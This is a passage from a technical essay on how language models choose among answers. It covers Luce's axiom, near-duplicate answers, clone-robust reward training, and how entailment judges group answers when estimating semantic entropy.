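Here s stands for a dwelling, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the dwellings within a community are. The formula is the same as for a class of strings, with 1 − σ in place of the temperature. The bonus for n equally good dwellings is (1 − σ) log n. If σ is 0, every dwelling counts as a separate alternative, as in Luce's rule. As σ approaches 1, two equally good dwellings come closer to counting as one.

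Researchers can estimate the size of the bonus from data. McFadden cites a study of neighbourhood choice in Washington, D.C., in which Steven Lerman estimated the coefficient of log n at 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094. The estimate is more than five standard errors from both extremes, 0 and 1. At that estimate, doubling the number of dwellings in a neighbourhood multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 1.4, whereas Luce's rule would double them.

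For the three pet words with equal utilities, the coefficient makes this difference:

| Coefficient of log n | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Luce's rule) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.492 (Lerman's estimate for housing) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* points out that independence of irrelevant alternatives holds within a nest but not between alternatives in different nests. If "cat" and "feline" share a nest and "dog" is in another, the odds between "cat" and "feline" don't depend on the other options, but adding "feline" changes the odds between "cat" and "dog". The odds between two whole nests don't depend on any third nest. Choice between classes can therefore obey Luce's axiom even if choice between strings violates it, so a violation caused by adding a synonym is not evidence against the axiom for classes.

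### Removing a string or listing an option

The simplest way to remove a string from a language model's menu is to keep the prompt unchanged and resample whenever the model gives that string. The remaining strings keep the same odds relative to one another, so Luce's axiom holds by construction. Since every model passes this test, passing it is not evidence that a model has consistent preferences.

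Blocking a token while the model is writing has a different effect from discarding a finished answer. In the example with "Rome" and the two Paris answers, discarding "It is Paris" and drawing again raises "Rome" from 0.40 to 0.57. But if a researcher blocks the word "is" after "It", the model still opens with "It" 60% of the time and must then write "It's Paris". "Rome" stays at 0.40, and "It's Paris" receives all the lost probability, as in a nested logit model with σ close to 1. It does so because it shares an opening with the blocked answer, so "Paris" on its own would gain nothing even though it means the same.

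Listing the options in the prompt changes the context, so the axiom needs testing, as Buchanan and Foster did with their portfolios. Suppose a model gives every listed option a positive probability. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prism-1* that it obeys the axiom and is unaffected by the order of the options in every context if and only if it is a softmax over scores that each depend only on the question and one option. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, meets this condition by design only if no token that helps to score one option can receive information from the text of another.

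Language models given ordinary prompts don't satisfy Luce's axiom. Teng and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B to answer by letter, then added one irrelevant option to each question in five test sets. This moved an average of 3.8 and 4.0 percentage points of probability among the original options, and switched about 3% of answers from one original option to another. The team's own method, Prism-1, scores each option in isolation and had no such shifts. Its accuracy was within one point of the letter-based models'.

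But a method that obeys the axiom exactly has Debreu's problem with near-duplicates. If someone adds a copy of an option, Prism-1 gives the copy about the same score, which lowers the probability of every other option by the same factor. Teng and colleagues note that merging duplicates before the model scores them avoids this. Someone must then decide which options mean the same thing.

### A test with paraphrases

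In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested what happens when the added option is a paraphrase. They studied jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the test items and analysis code before collecting data from almost 300,000 calls to the model.

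The texts were mostly requests from customers, such as questions to a bank, and the options were labels for what the customer wanted. For each text, Rajput and colleagues first offered two labels, the right one and its strongest wrong rival. Then they added a third. They concentrated on the 647 texts, out of 2,500, for which the model had given both labels at least 5%. The model's answers vary between identical calls, so they repeated the calls and subtracted the random variation. The remaining shifts in the log odds between the two original labels, measured as a root mean square, were as follows on the two main sets of texts:

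| Added option | Shift in log odds (nats) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 |
| Label similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 |
| Label similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 |

For comparison, the random variation was 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76.

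The paraphrase makes it possible to compare Luce's rule with Tversky's elimination by aspects, under which an exact copy takes probability only from its original. The average probabilities were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tversky's prediction | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
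| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right answer kept nearly all its probability, close to Tversky's prediction, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the wrong answer's share, so neither prediction is quite right. In a quarter of cases, though, the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording.

If the two wordings count as one class, adding the second raised the probability of that class only from 0.344 to 0.360, whereas Luce's rule applied to strings predicts a rise to 0.51.

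Grouping strings by meaning does not make the axiom hold. The unrelated news topic is a whole class of its own, and adding it shifted the odds between the other two labels even though it received no more than 0.1% of the probability. This is direct evidence that the odds between two meanings can depend on what else is on the list. The shift grew as the list got longer. When most of the options were unrelated, it reached 0.68 for a list of 32 and 1.02 for a list of 255.

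Rajput and colleagues also tested two small models on the same texts. One, Kev-4B, scores each option separately. Its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03, but the paraphrase took probability from the right answer almost as Luce's rule predicts. The other, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had the whole list in its prompt, and one added option shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10. Asking jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all the dependence on the list, but choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

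These results come from one version of one commercial model. Each text also had a correct label, so the probabilities are closer to beliefs about which label is right than to preferences. A similar test in which the options were only a matter of taste would be better evidence about choice.

### Learning from people's choices

Near-duplicates also cause problems when developers train chatbots on human feedback. The following results concern how people choose between texts and what a model learns from those choices. They do not test how a language model chooses its own answers.

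In the usual procedure, people pick their favourite answer from a list, and a reward model learns a score for each answer. Training fits the scores to the picks using Luce's formula, with the exponential of each score as that answer's weight.

Xu and colleagues show how this can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. If the list has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people pick them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Fitting Luce's formula to these percentages gives the less popular kind a score log(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the popular kind. With one answer of each kind, the popular kind would correctly score higher, by log(3/2), or 0.41.

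They found the same reversal in an experiment with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers, and GPT-4 wrote fuller ones that also mentioned, for example, the Manhattan Project. GPT-4 also replaced the human judges. Its instructions asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%, and it picked a fuller answer in about 70% of cases.

When each list had one answer of each kind, the reward model agreed with the judge on about 70% of test pairs. When each list had one concise answer and three fuller ones, agreement dropped below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the concise answers higher. The three fuller answers split their combined 70% share, so each got about 23%, less than the concise answer's 30%. Counting the fuller answers as one class would have restored their majority. Xu and colleagues report results for only one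 question, but the arithmetic applies to any list with several near-equivalent answers.

Some training methods have a related problem even with pairs, because they use the language model's own probability for a string as its score. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer the first of two ideas. After training on pairs with one wording of each, every wording of the first idea is 1.5 times as probable as every wording of the second. If both ideas have ten wordings, the first idea has a total probability of 60%, as it should. But if the second idea has 100 wordings, it again gets a bonus for having many, and the first idea's total is 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long messages, because a long message usually has more possible wordings, but they demonstrated the effect only in proofs and simulations.

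### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a remedy in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very close to an existing one barely changes the scores. More exactly, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no score by more than δ, and the new answer's score is within δ of the existing one's.

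They prove that the standard method fails this test even when people only compare pairs. It fails because it ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose answer a beats b in 40% of comparisons and c in 85%, while b beats c in 60%. The average win rate is 62.5% for a and 60% for b, so a ranks first. Now add an exact copy of b, which b beats half the time. The average drops to 55% for a but only to about 57% for b, so b ranks first although nobody's preferences have changed. This reversal is possible because people have different tastes and one set of scores cannot fit all three comparisons.

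The proposed method gives near-copies less weight in training. It represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts are close together, and weights the answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose the space is a square with answers at three of its corners. The answer at the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the others have 0.375 each. If a new answer is added very close to one of the outer corners, it mostly splits the weight of the answer already there. Their combined weight is 0.42, up from 0.375, while the other outer answer has 0.34 and the middle one has 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each person's valuations change gradually from one point to the next.

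One experiment compared the standard and weighted methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and stood in for people who care about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. The example was designed to show the problem, so it does not indicate how often near-copies distort real training data.

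The weighted method doesn't need sharp classes, but it needs a measure of distance between texts and a decision about which possible answers the space includes. If the measure places two contradictory answers close together, the method treats them as near-copies and reduces the weight of both.

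## How far the menu depends on the entailment judge

The judges that group answers by meaning make mistakes and apply different standards, so two judges can produce different menus from the same ten answers.

### Four kinds of judge

The first judge was Kuhn and colleagues' DeBERTa classifier, trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment.

A prompted language model can also judge entailment, as GPT-3.5 did for Farquhar and colleagues. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini instead. A menu that depends on a commercial judge may therefore be impossible to reproduce.

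The third kind of judge is an encoder, a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings, and a clustering algorithm puts answers with nearby embeddings in the same class. An encoder runs once per answer, so ten answers take ten runs, whereas comparing every pair in both directions takes ninety. But answers on the same subject can contradict each other and may still land in the same class, and someone has to choose how close two embeddings must be for their answers to count as equivalent.

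Hoche and colleagues built the fourth kind, an encoder trained specifically to recognise answers that agree.

### Agreement with human labels

To check DeBERTa, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

McCabe and colleagues compared whole partitions, using questions with several right answers, such as a request for a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each of 131 questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers into classes. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, compare a judge's classes with that person's:

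- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers on which the judge and the person agree, whether they put the two answers together or apart.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index looks only at pairs that someone put together. It is the number of pairs that both put together, divided by the geometric mean of the number the judge put together and the number the person did.
- Normalized mutual information measures how much one partition reveals about the other. It is twice the information they share, divided by the sum of their entropies.

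Suppose a person sorts five answers into three for Paris and two for Rome. If a judge puts one of the Paris answers in a class of its own, the three measures are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.78. If the judge puts all five answers in one class, they are 0.40, 0.63 and 0. The Fowlkes–Mallows index, the second measure, is thus lenient towards a judge that merges too much.

For questions whose answers had more than one meaning, the averages were:

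| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, automatic radius | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

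The two entailment judges disagreed with the person on about 15% of pairs. Embeddings did about as well at the smallest radius, but their results depend heavily on the radius. At 0.15, the classes barely resembled the person's, although the Fowlkes–Mallows index was still 0.79.

The standard of comparison is also uncertain, because another person might have sorted the answers differently, just as Bowman's annotators often disagreed about entailment.

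### How pair errors add up

A judge that is right about most pairs can still get most menus wrong. Suppose ten answers have the same meaning, and the judge is right 92.7% of the time, with independent errors. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues compares each later answer with the first, so the judge must get all nine comparisons right for the answers to form one class. The probability is 0.927⁹, or about 0.51. With twenty answers, it falls to about 0.24.

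If the ten answers divide evenly between two meanings, the algorithm needs thirteen correct comparisons. The four answers that join the first class take one each, the answer that starts the second class takes one, and the four that join the second class take two each. The probability of a correct menu drops to 0.37.

If the entailment judge fails to match one of ten paraphrases with the others, the ten split into classes of nine and one, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. McCabe and colleagues point out that missed matches can inflate the estimate of semantic entropy. A small sample lowers the estimate because it misses rare classes.

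Real errors aren't independent, because DeBERTa gives the same result whenever it compares the same two strings in the same context. Suppose six of the answers are "Paris" and four are "It's Paris". One decision then determines whether the two wordings share a class, so the menu is more likely to be right than the calculation suggests. But if that decision is wrong, the answers split into classes of six and four, and the entropy is 0.67. Drawing more answers doesn't help, since the same error recurs.

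The grouping rule determines which errors do the most damage. Merging along chains makes most missed matches harmless, because an answer needs only one link to its class. But a single false match joins two whole classes. Five answers naming Paris and five naming Rome form 25 pairs that should not match. If the judge wrongly matches 2% of such pairs, independently, all ten answers end up in one class about 40% of the time. In the original algorithm, a false match usually misplaces only one answer.

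### Four tests of the judges

Hoche and colleagues divide methods such as semantic entropy into two parts. An operator compares the answers in pairs and fills a table S with the results, and an aggregator F turns the table into a score:

U = F(S)

Semantic entropy and Kernel Language Entropy combine comparisons between answers differently, but both usually get those comparisons from an entailment classifier. Researchers have mostly worked on how to combine the comparisons and have used existing classifiers to make them. For a theory of choice, the classifier matters more, because it determines which answers can count as one alternative.

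To find out how ready-made operators fail, Hoche and colleagues built four sets of pairs from answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Three sets had 1,000 pairs. The set with shared endings had 491, because few natural answers meet that condition. They later ran their own encoder on the same pairs:

| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Judge tested | Its average score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
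| A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | No | Llama's internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest right answers | Yes | DeBERTa | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | DeBERTa | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The scores for encoders and internal states are similarities, and those for DeBERTa are probabilities of entailment.

In the first test, the two sentences differ only in whether they name Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*, so a general encoder rates them as very similar. It gave only 0.36 to the pairs in the fourth test, even though those pairs agree. Any threshold would therefore misclassify either many pairs that agree or many that don't.

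The second test uses the internal state at the last token of an answer. "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" end with the same words, which hides the different names.

The result of the third test depends partly on how equivalence is defined. The shortest answer to the question about *The Origin of Species* is "Charles Darwin", while the longest adds that he published it in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so a perfect judge of mutual entailment would separate the two. Hoche and colleagues count them as the same because both correctly answer the question, which is the standard of the purpose view. DeBERTa's low score is therefore evidence against mutual entailment as a standard as well as against DeBERTa.

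The fourth test is better evidence of a classifier error. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other in the context of the question, but DeBERTa was trained on complete sentences and does badly when one text is a bare name.

### An encoder trained to recognise agreement

The new encoder starts as an ordinary sentence encoder and learns from groups of three answers to the same question, two right and one wrong. Training tries to make the similarity of the two right answers exceed that of a right and a wrong one by at least 0.2. The penalty for each group is

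max(0, similarity of right and wrong − similarity of right and right + 0.2)

If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the right and wrong answers have a similarity of 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 and training pushes the wrong answer away. Once the similarity between the right and wrong answers has fallen to 0.7, the penalty is zero.

Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions, and 1,720 questions had the necessary mix of right and wrong answers. The encoder improved most when its training included wrong answers to the same question. A score based on its embeddings had an average AUROC of 0.679 before training. Training on right answers alone lowered it to 0.650. Including wrong answers from other questions raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Answers to the same question share a topic and much of their wording,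 so the encoder has to learn which part of an answer states the fact.

They then put the encoder into seven existing methods and tested each on 18 combinations of model and question set. AUROC rose in 120 of the 126 comparisons. For the six methods that compare several answers, average AUROC rose from 0.61–0.68 to 0.72–0.76, so changing the judge made at least as much difference as changing the formula. The encoder was also about thirty times faster, taking 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, while DeBERTa took more than a second.

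The seventh method uses the token probabilities of a single answer, without any grouping. The encoder raised its average from 0.640 to 0.678 by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the fact. Three of the six comparisons that showed no gain came from this method, on one set of questions.

These gains are strong evidence that ready-made judges limit error prediction, but they don't show that the new classes are correct. The four tests used the same kind of data as the encoder's training, which gives the encoder an advantage. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same class if their similarity exceeds 0.5. Contradictory pairs in the first test averaged 0.45, and matching pairs in the fourth averaged 0.57. Both averages are so close to the threshold that the encoder probably still misclassifies many such pairs.

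Raising the threshold improved the predictions. Average AUROC for discrete semantic entropy was 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold tested. But at 0.7 a typical pair from the fourth test would fall into two classes. A researcher who picked the threshold by AUROC might get a menu that lists "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as separate options.

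### Programs that all look alike

DeBERTa tends to put prose answers that agree in separate classes, but it makes the opposite mistake with computer programs. When Bouchard and colleagues tested it, it put nearly all the programs in one class. If all the programs for a problem are in one class, the menu has a single alternative with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero. If this happens for every problem, all the scores are tied and AUROC is exactly 0.5, which explains why most of the results were close to chance.

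The classifier's probabilities contained more information than its labels. A score based on the average probability that two programs don't contradict each other had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 for Python and 0.67 to 0.79 for SQL. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL is easier for the classifier because its commands look more like English.

A judge's accuracy on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. The 92.7% figure comes from short answers to trivia questions and doesn't apply to programs, where even the typical direction of the errors is different.

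Prompted judges also differ from one another. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether programs behave alike. Switching to a smaller Gemini model changed AUROC by at most 0.02, while switching to GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07.

### Similar scores from different menus

Farquhar and colleagues reported that switching between ready-made judges made little difference to error prediction. Hoche and colleagues argue that this is because none of those judges suited the task.

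Other results show that even ready-made parts can make a large difference. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combined several of them. Their procedure merges identical answers, then answers with very similar embeddings, and then answers that an entailment classifier matches. Finally, it reconsiders borderline pairs. Using it in place of the usual grouping for semantic entropy changed AUROC as follows, on 500 questions from each source:

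| Questions | Model | Usual grouping | Combined grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with the passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| SQuAD, without the passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD, without the passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.833 |

The gain ranges from 0.016 to 0.173, so whether the judge matters a lot or a little depends on the questions and the model.

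The menu can change even when AUROC stays the same. Suppose one judge groups answers correctly and another also separates short answers from full sentences. If half the answers in every class are short, the second judge splits each class in two and adds log 2, or 0.69, to the entropy of every question. The ranking of questions by entropy doesn't change, so AUROC is identical, but every menu now has twice as many alternatives, each half as probable as the original.

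If the judge splits some classes but not others, it can change which alternative is most probable. Counting every wording separately had the same effect, making "Rome" more probable than any single wording of "Paris".

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces DeBERTa with embeddings and a clustering algorithm called K-medoids, which builds each class around one of the actual answers. The algorithm tries different numbers of classes, rejects any result with a loosely packed class, and looks for classes that are compact and far apart. The paper tested seven methods on four models and five sets of questions, and this one had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. Its scores were often close to those of ordinary semantic entropy, for example 0.801 against 0.784 for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA.

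But the menus must often differ. The algorithm considers only results with at least two classes, unless all the embeddings are nearly identical. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" would therefore form at least two classes. The algorithm also can't give each of ten answers its own class, even if all ten disagree. For each model and set of questions, Raveendran and colleagues chose the settings for compactness and the number of classes that gave the highest AUROC. They didn't compare the classes with human labels.

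The method can thus predict errors as well as semantic entropy does, even though it cannot recognise ten paraphrases as one answer. Anyone who wants to use the classes as a menu needs to check them directly, as McCabe and colleagues did.

### Estimating entropy with an unreliable judge

Two mathematical papers from October 2026 study how well any method could estimate semantic entropy from a weak judge's decisions.

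Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, assume that a model gives n answers, whose meanings are drawn independently from at most K possibilities. The judge compares every pair of answers. It declares two answers equivalent with probability q + Δ if they share a meaning and with probability q if they don't, and its decisions are independent once the meanings are fixed. They also assume that the researcher knows q and Δ, perhaps from testing the judge on labelled pairs. Δ measures how well the judge distinguishes pairs that share a meaning from pairs that don't, and when it is zero the judge's decisions are unrelated to meaning.

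If q is 0.30 and Δ is 0.20, the judge often gets a pair wrong. Suppose it declares 41.6% of a large number of pairs equivalent. Subtracting the 30% that would occur anyway and dividing by 0.20 gives 0.58, which estimates the probability that two random answers share a meaning. If there are only two meanings, their probabilities must be 0.7 and 0.3, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the entropy is 0.61.

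With more meanings, one also needs the probability that three or more answers all share a meaning. Yu and Liu estimate this probability by multiplying corrected decisions along trees, which are sets of links that connect a group of answers without forming a loop.

This method never sorts the answers. In the example, it shows that one meaning has a probability of 0.7, but not whether that meaning is Paris or Rome. An unreliable judge may therefore be good enough for measuring uncertainty this way but useless for drawing up a menu.

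The theorems concern judges so weak that the product nΔ² is close to zero, which means that even all the comparisons involving one answer reveal little about its meaning. To study such judges, mathematicians let Δ shrink as n grows. The accuracy of the best estimate depends on

N = n^K Δ^(2K−2)

Halving Δ divides N by 16 if there are up to three meanings and by 256 if there are up to five. Making up for this takes about 2.5 times as many answers in the first case and 3 times as many in the second.

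The problem is much harder when two or more meanings can be rare. If no meaning is rare, the worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the error with one rare meaning is close to that. If up to s meanings can be rare, with s at least 2, the error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/s), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 100 times the N when s is 2 and 10,000 times when s is 4.

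The estimate also never becomes reliable if Δ shrinks too quickly as n grows. When Δ shrinks like n^(−γ), the error goes to zero for every possible distribution only if γ is less than K/(2K − 2), where K is the number of meanings. This limit falls from 3/4 for three meanings to 5/8 for five, so a judge has to be better when there are more meanings to tell apart.

### Errors that depend on the pair

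A real judge is more likely to confuse Amsterdam East with Amsterdam West than with Utrecht. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the chance that the judge declares two answers equivalent depend on the answers' meanings. They work with three meanings and assume that the researcher knows all these chances.

Two distributions of answers can have different entropies but the same share of matched pairs. Suppose a judge always matches answers with the same meaning, matches East with West half the time, and never matches either with Utrecht. It matches 75% of pairs if East and West each have a probability of 0.5, and also if East has a probability of 0.854 and Utrecht 0.146. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Comparisons within larger groups of answers can distinguish the two cases,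 but they are noisier when the judge is weak.

The best possible rates for three meanings depend on the kind of error. The middle column shows how much the worst-case squared error falls when the number of answers grows tenfold and Δ shrinks like n^(−0.55). The last column gives the limit on how fast Δ can shrink:

| Judge | Error falls by a factor of | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates for all meanings | 2.5 | 3/4 |
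| Recognises some meanings better than others, but false matches are equally likely for all pairs | 1.3 | 5/8 |
| False matches also depend on the pair | 1.7 | 2/3 or 5/8 |

The second row holds for almost every judge of its kind, and the third holds for a large class of judges that Liu and colleagues define. Errors that depend on the pair being judged are worse than uniform errors, but they can be easier to handle than differences in how well the judge recognises each meaning.

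The limit in the last row is 2/3 unless there are two distributions with different entropies that look the same in every tree of up to four answers. If such a pair exists, telling the two apart requires groups of five, and the limit drops to 5/8. In a random sample of judges from that class, about three quarters had such a pair.

These results describe what happens as the number of answers grows and the judge weakens, so they offer little guidance for the usual ten answers. They also assume that the judge's errors are independent once the meanings are fixed, even when the error rates depend on the pair. A deterministic classifier such as DeBERTa breaks this assumption whenever a model repeats its wording. Researchers also rarely know how often a judge confuses each pair of meanings. To find out, they would need to list the meanings and label examples of each, which amounts to drawing up the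 menu before using the judge.

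## How context and level of detail change the menu

Even a judge that never made a mistake could sort the same ten answers in more than one way. Two answers may mean the same thing in reply to one question but not another. They may also agree on the year of an event when only one gives the day, so whether they count as equivalent depends on the level of detail required.

### Showing the judge the question

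A bare "Paris" makes no claim, so the judge needs the question as well as the two answers. How it gets the question depends on the kind of judge:

- DeBERTa compares two texts, so Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer. One text is then "What is the capital of France? Paris", and the other has the same question followed by the longer answer.
- A prompted language model needs the question only once. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer entails the second.
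- An encoder processes one text at a time. Raveendran and colleagues therefore combine the question and the answer in a template before they compute the embedding.

Repeating the question may cause its own errors, because every pair of texts then shares many words, which can mislead a general encoder.

Having one judge sort the same answers with and without the question would isolate the question's effect. McCabe and colleagues describe both versions of DeBERTa but report agreement with human labels only for the version without the question. That version did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, and they used it in their main experiments because it cost less. Comparing these two judges can't isolate the question's effect, because they are different models.

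Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, made a cleaner comparison, though for pairs of answers and not for whole menus. They showed people a question, a Wikipedia passage, a reference answer and a program's answer, and asked whether the program's answer could replace the reference. They then trained three versions of a classifier to predict these ratings:

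| What the classifier sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two answers | 89.3% |
| The answers and the question | 90.7% |
| The answers, the question and the passage | 89.5% |

Including the question adds only 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that most pairs are easy to judge without it. For some pairs, though, whether the replies count as one alternative or two depends on the question. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are equivalent replies to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", but they would not be equivalent if the question were about schools.

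Giving the classifier the passage lowered its accuracy, perhaps because only 2% to 3% of answer pairs require a close reading of it, which leaves few examples to learn from. One such pair is "women" and "Queen Bees", as answers to a question about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future. Only the passage shows that "Queen Bees" is a metaphor for women.

Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the date. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent replies to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

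According to *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* (2002), equivalence also depends on what the questioner and the answerer both take for granted. If both know that Anna is the mayor, "Anna resigned" and "the mayor resigned" are the same answer. A judge that sees only the question and the answers may therefore count two alternatives where the user would count one.

### Questions with more than one reading

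A model asked "Who won the race?" may give different names because its information about the winner is poor, or because the question doesn't identify the race. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. They treat the user's intended question, z, as unknown, and have another model write several clarified versions of the original question as guesses at z. For a single answering model, the entropy of the answers then has two parts:

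H(answers) = average of H(answers | z) + specification uncertainty

The first part is the entropy that would remain after the user clarified the question. The second part, specification uncertainty, is the expected drop in entropy from the clarification.

Suppose the user is equally likely to mean the men's race or the women's race. For the men's race, the model answers "Ali" with probability 0.9 and "Ben" with 0.1. For the women's race, it answers "Carla" with 0.9 and "Dana" with 0.1. Without a clarification, the four names have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, and the entropy is 1.02 nats. A clarification lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats, so the ambiguity accounts for 0.69 nats. If both readings led to the same answers with the same probabilities, specification uncertainty would be zero, no matter how ambiguous the question was.

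The four names make a poor menu because they answer two different questions. Ali and Ben are alternative answers to one question, and Carla and Dana to the other, so "Ali" and "Carla" may both be right. The model seems evenly split between Ali and Carla on the combined menu, although it clearly favours one name on each separate menu.

Vashurin and colleagues tested their method on AmbigQA, which has questions with and without several readings. They used 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 unambiguous ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications of each, and groups of four or five models answered every clarification, with ten samples per model. With several models, the entropy has a third part, for disagreement between them. The table gives the range of AUROC across three groups of models, first for telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, and then for predicting wrong answers to the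 unambiguous ones:

| Score | Ambiguous questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.60–0.67 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Entropy remaining after clarification | 0.51–0.54 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Semantic entropy without clarifications | 0.49–0.50 | 0.77–0.84 |

Ordinary semantic entropy predicted errors well but was no better than chance at detecting ambiguity, so a researcher can't use it to tell when a menu mixes answers to different questions. Specification uncertainty detected ambiguity better but was far from reliable. For single models, which matter more for a theory of choice, its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.64.

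Missing information was easier to detect than ambiguity. In a second test, Vashurin and colleagues deleted the sentences that contained the answer from 1,000 passages. Specification uncertainty distinguished the edited passages from the originals with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for entropy without clarifications.

The clarifications may have given the answering models information they lacked, as well as settling which question the user meant. They raised the models' accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on the ambiguous questions, but also by 6 to 10 points on the unambiguous ones. Vashurin and colleagues had prompted GPT-5.6 Luna to add conditions based on real-world facts.

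Better grouping doesn't solve the problem of ambiguity. Ilia and Aziz sorted the answers to 50 ambiguous questions into semantic equivalence classes by hand. Semantic entropy based on these classes still predicted errors less well than the share of answers that an automatic judge rated adequate.

The calculation also assumes that the possible outcomes stay the same whichever question the user meant, because otherwise one could not compare the entropies before and after clarification. Vashurin and colleagues therefore pool all the answers and group them once. This works for the race, but their instructions to GPT-5.6 Luna include a harder case, in which "when" may ask for a year or for a date. Someone who wants the year would count "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same answer, but someone who wants the date would not. Clarification then changes the possible outcomes, so any shared set of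 classes is wrong for one of the two readings.

### The year or the day

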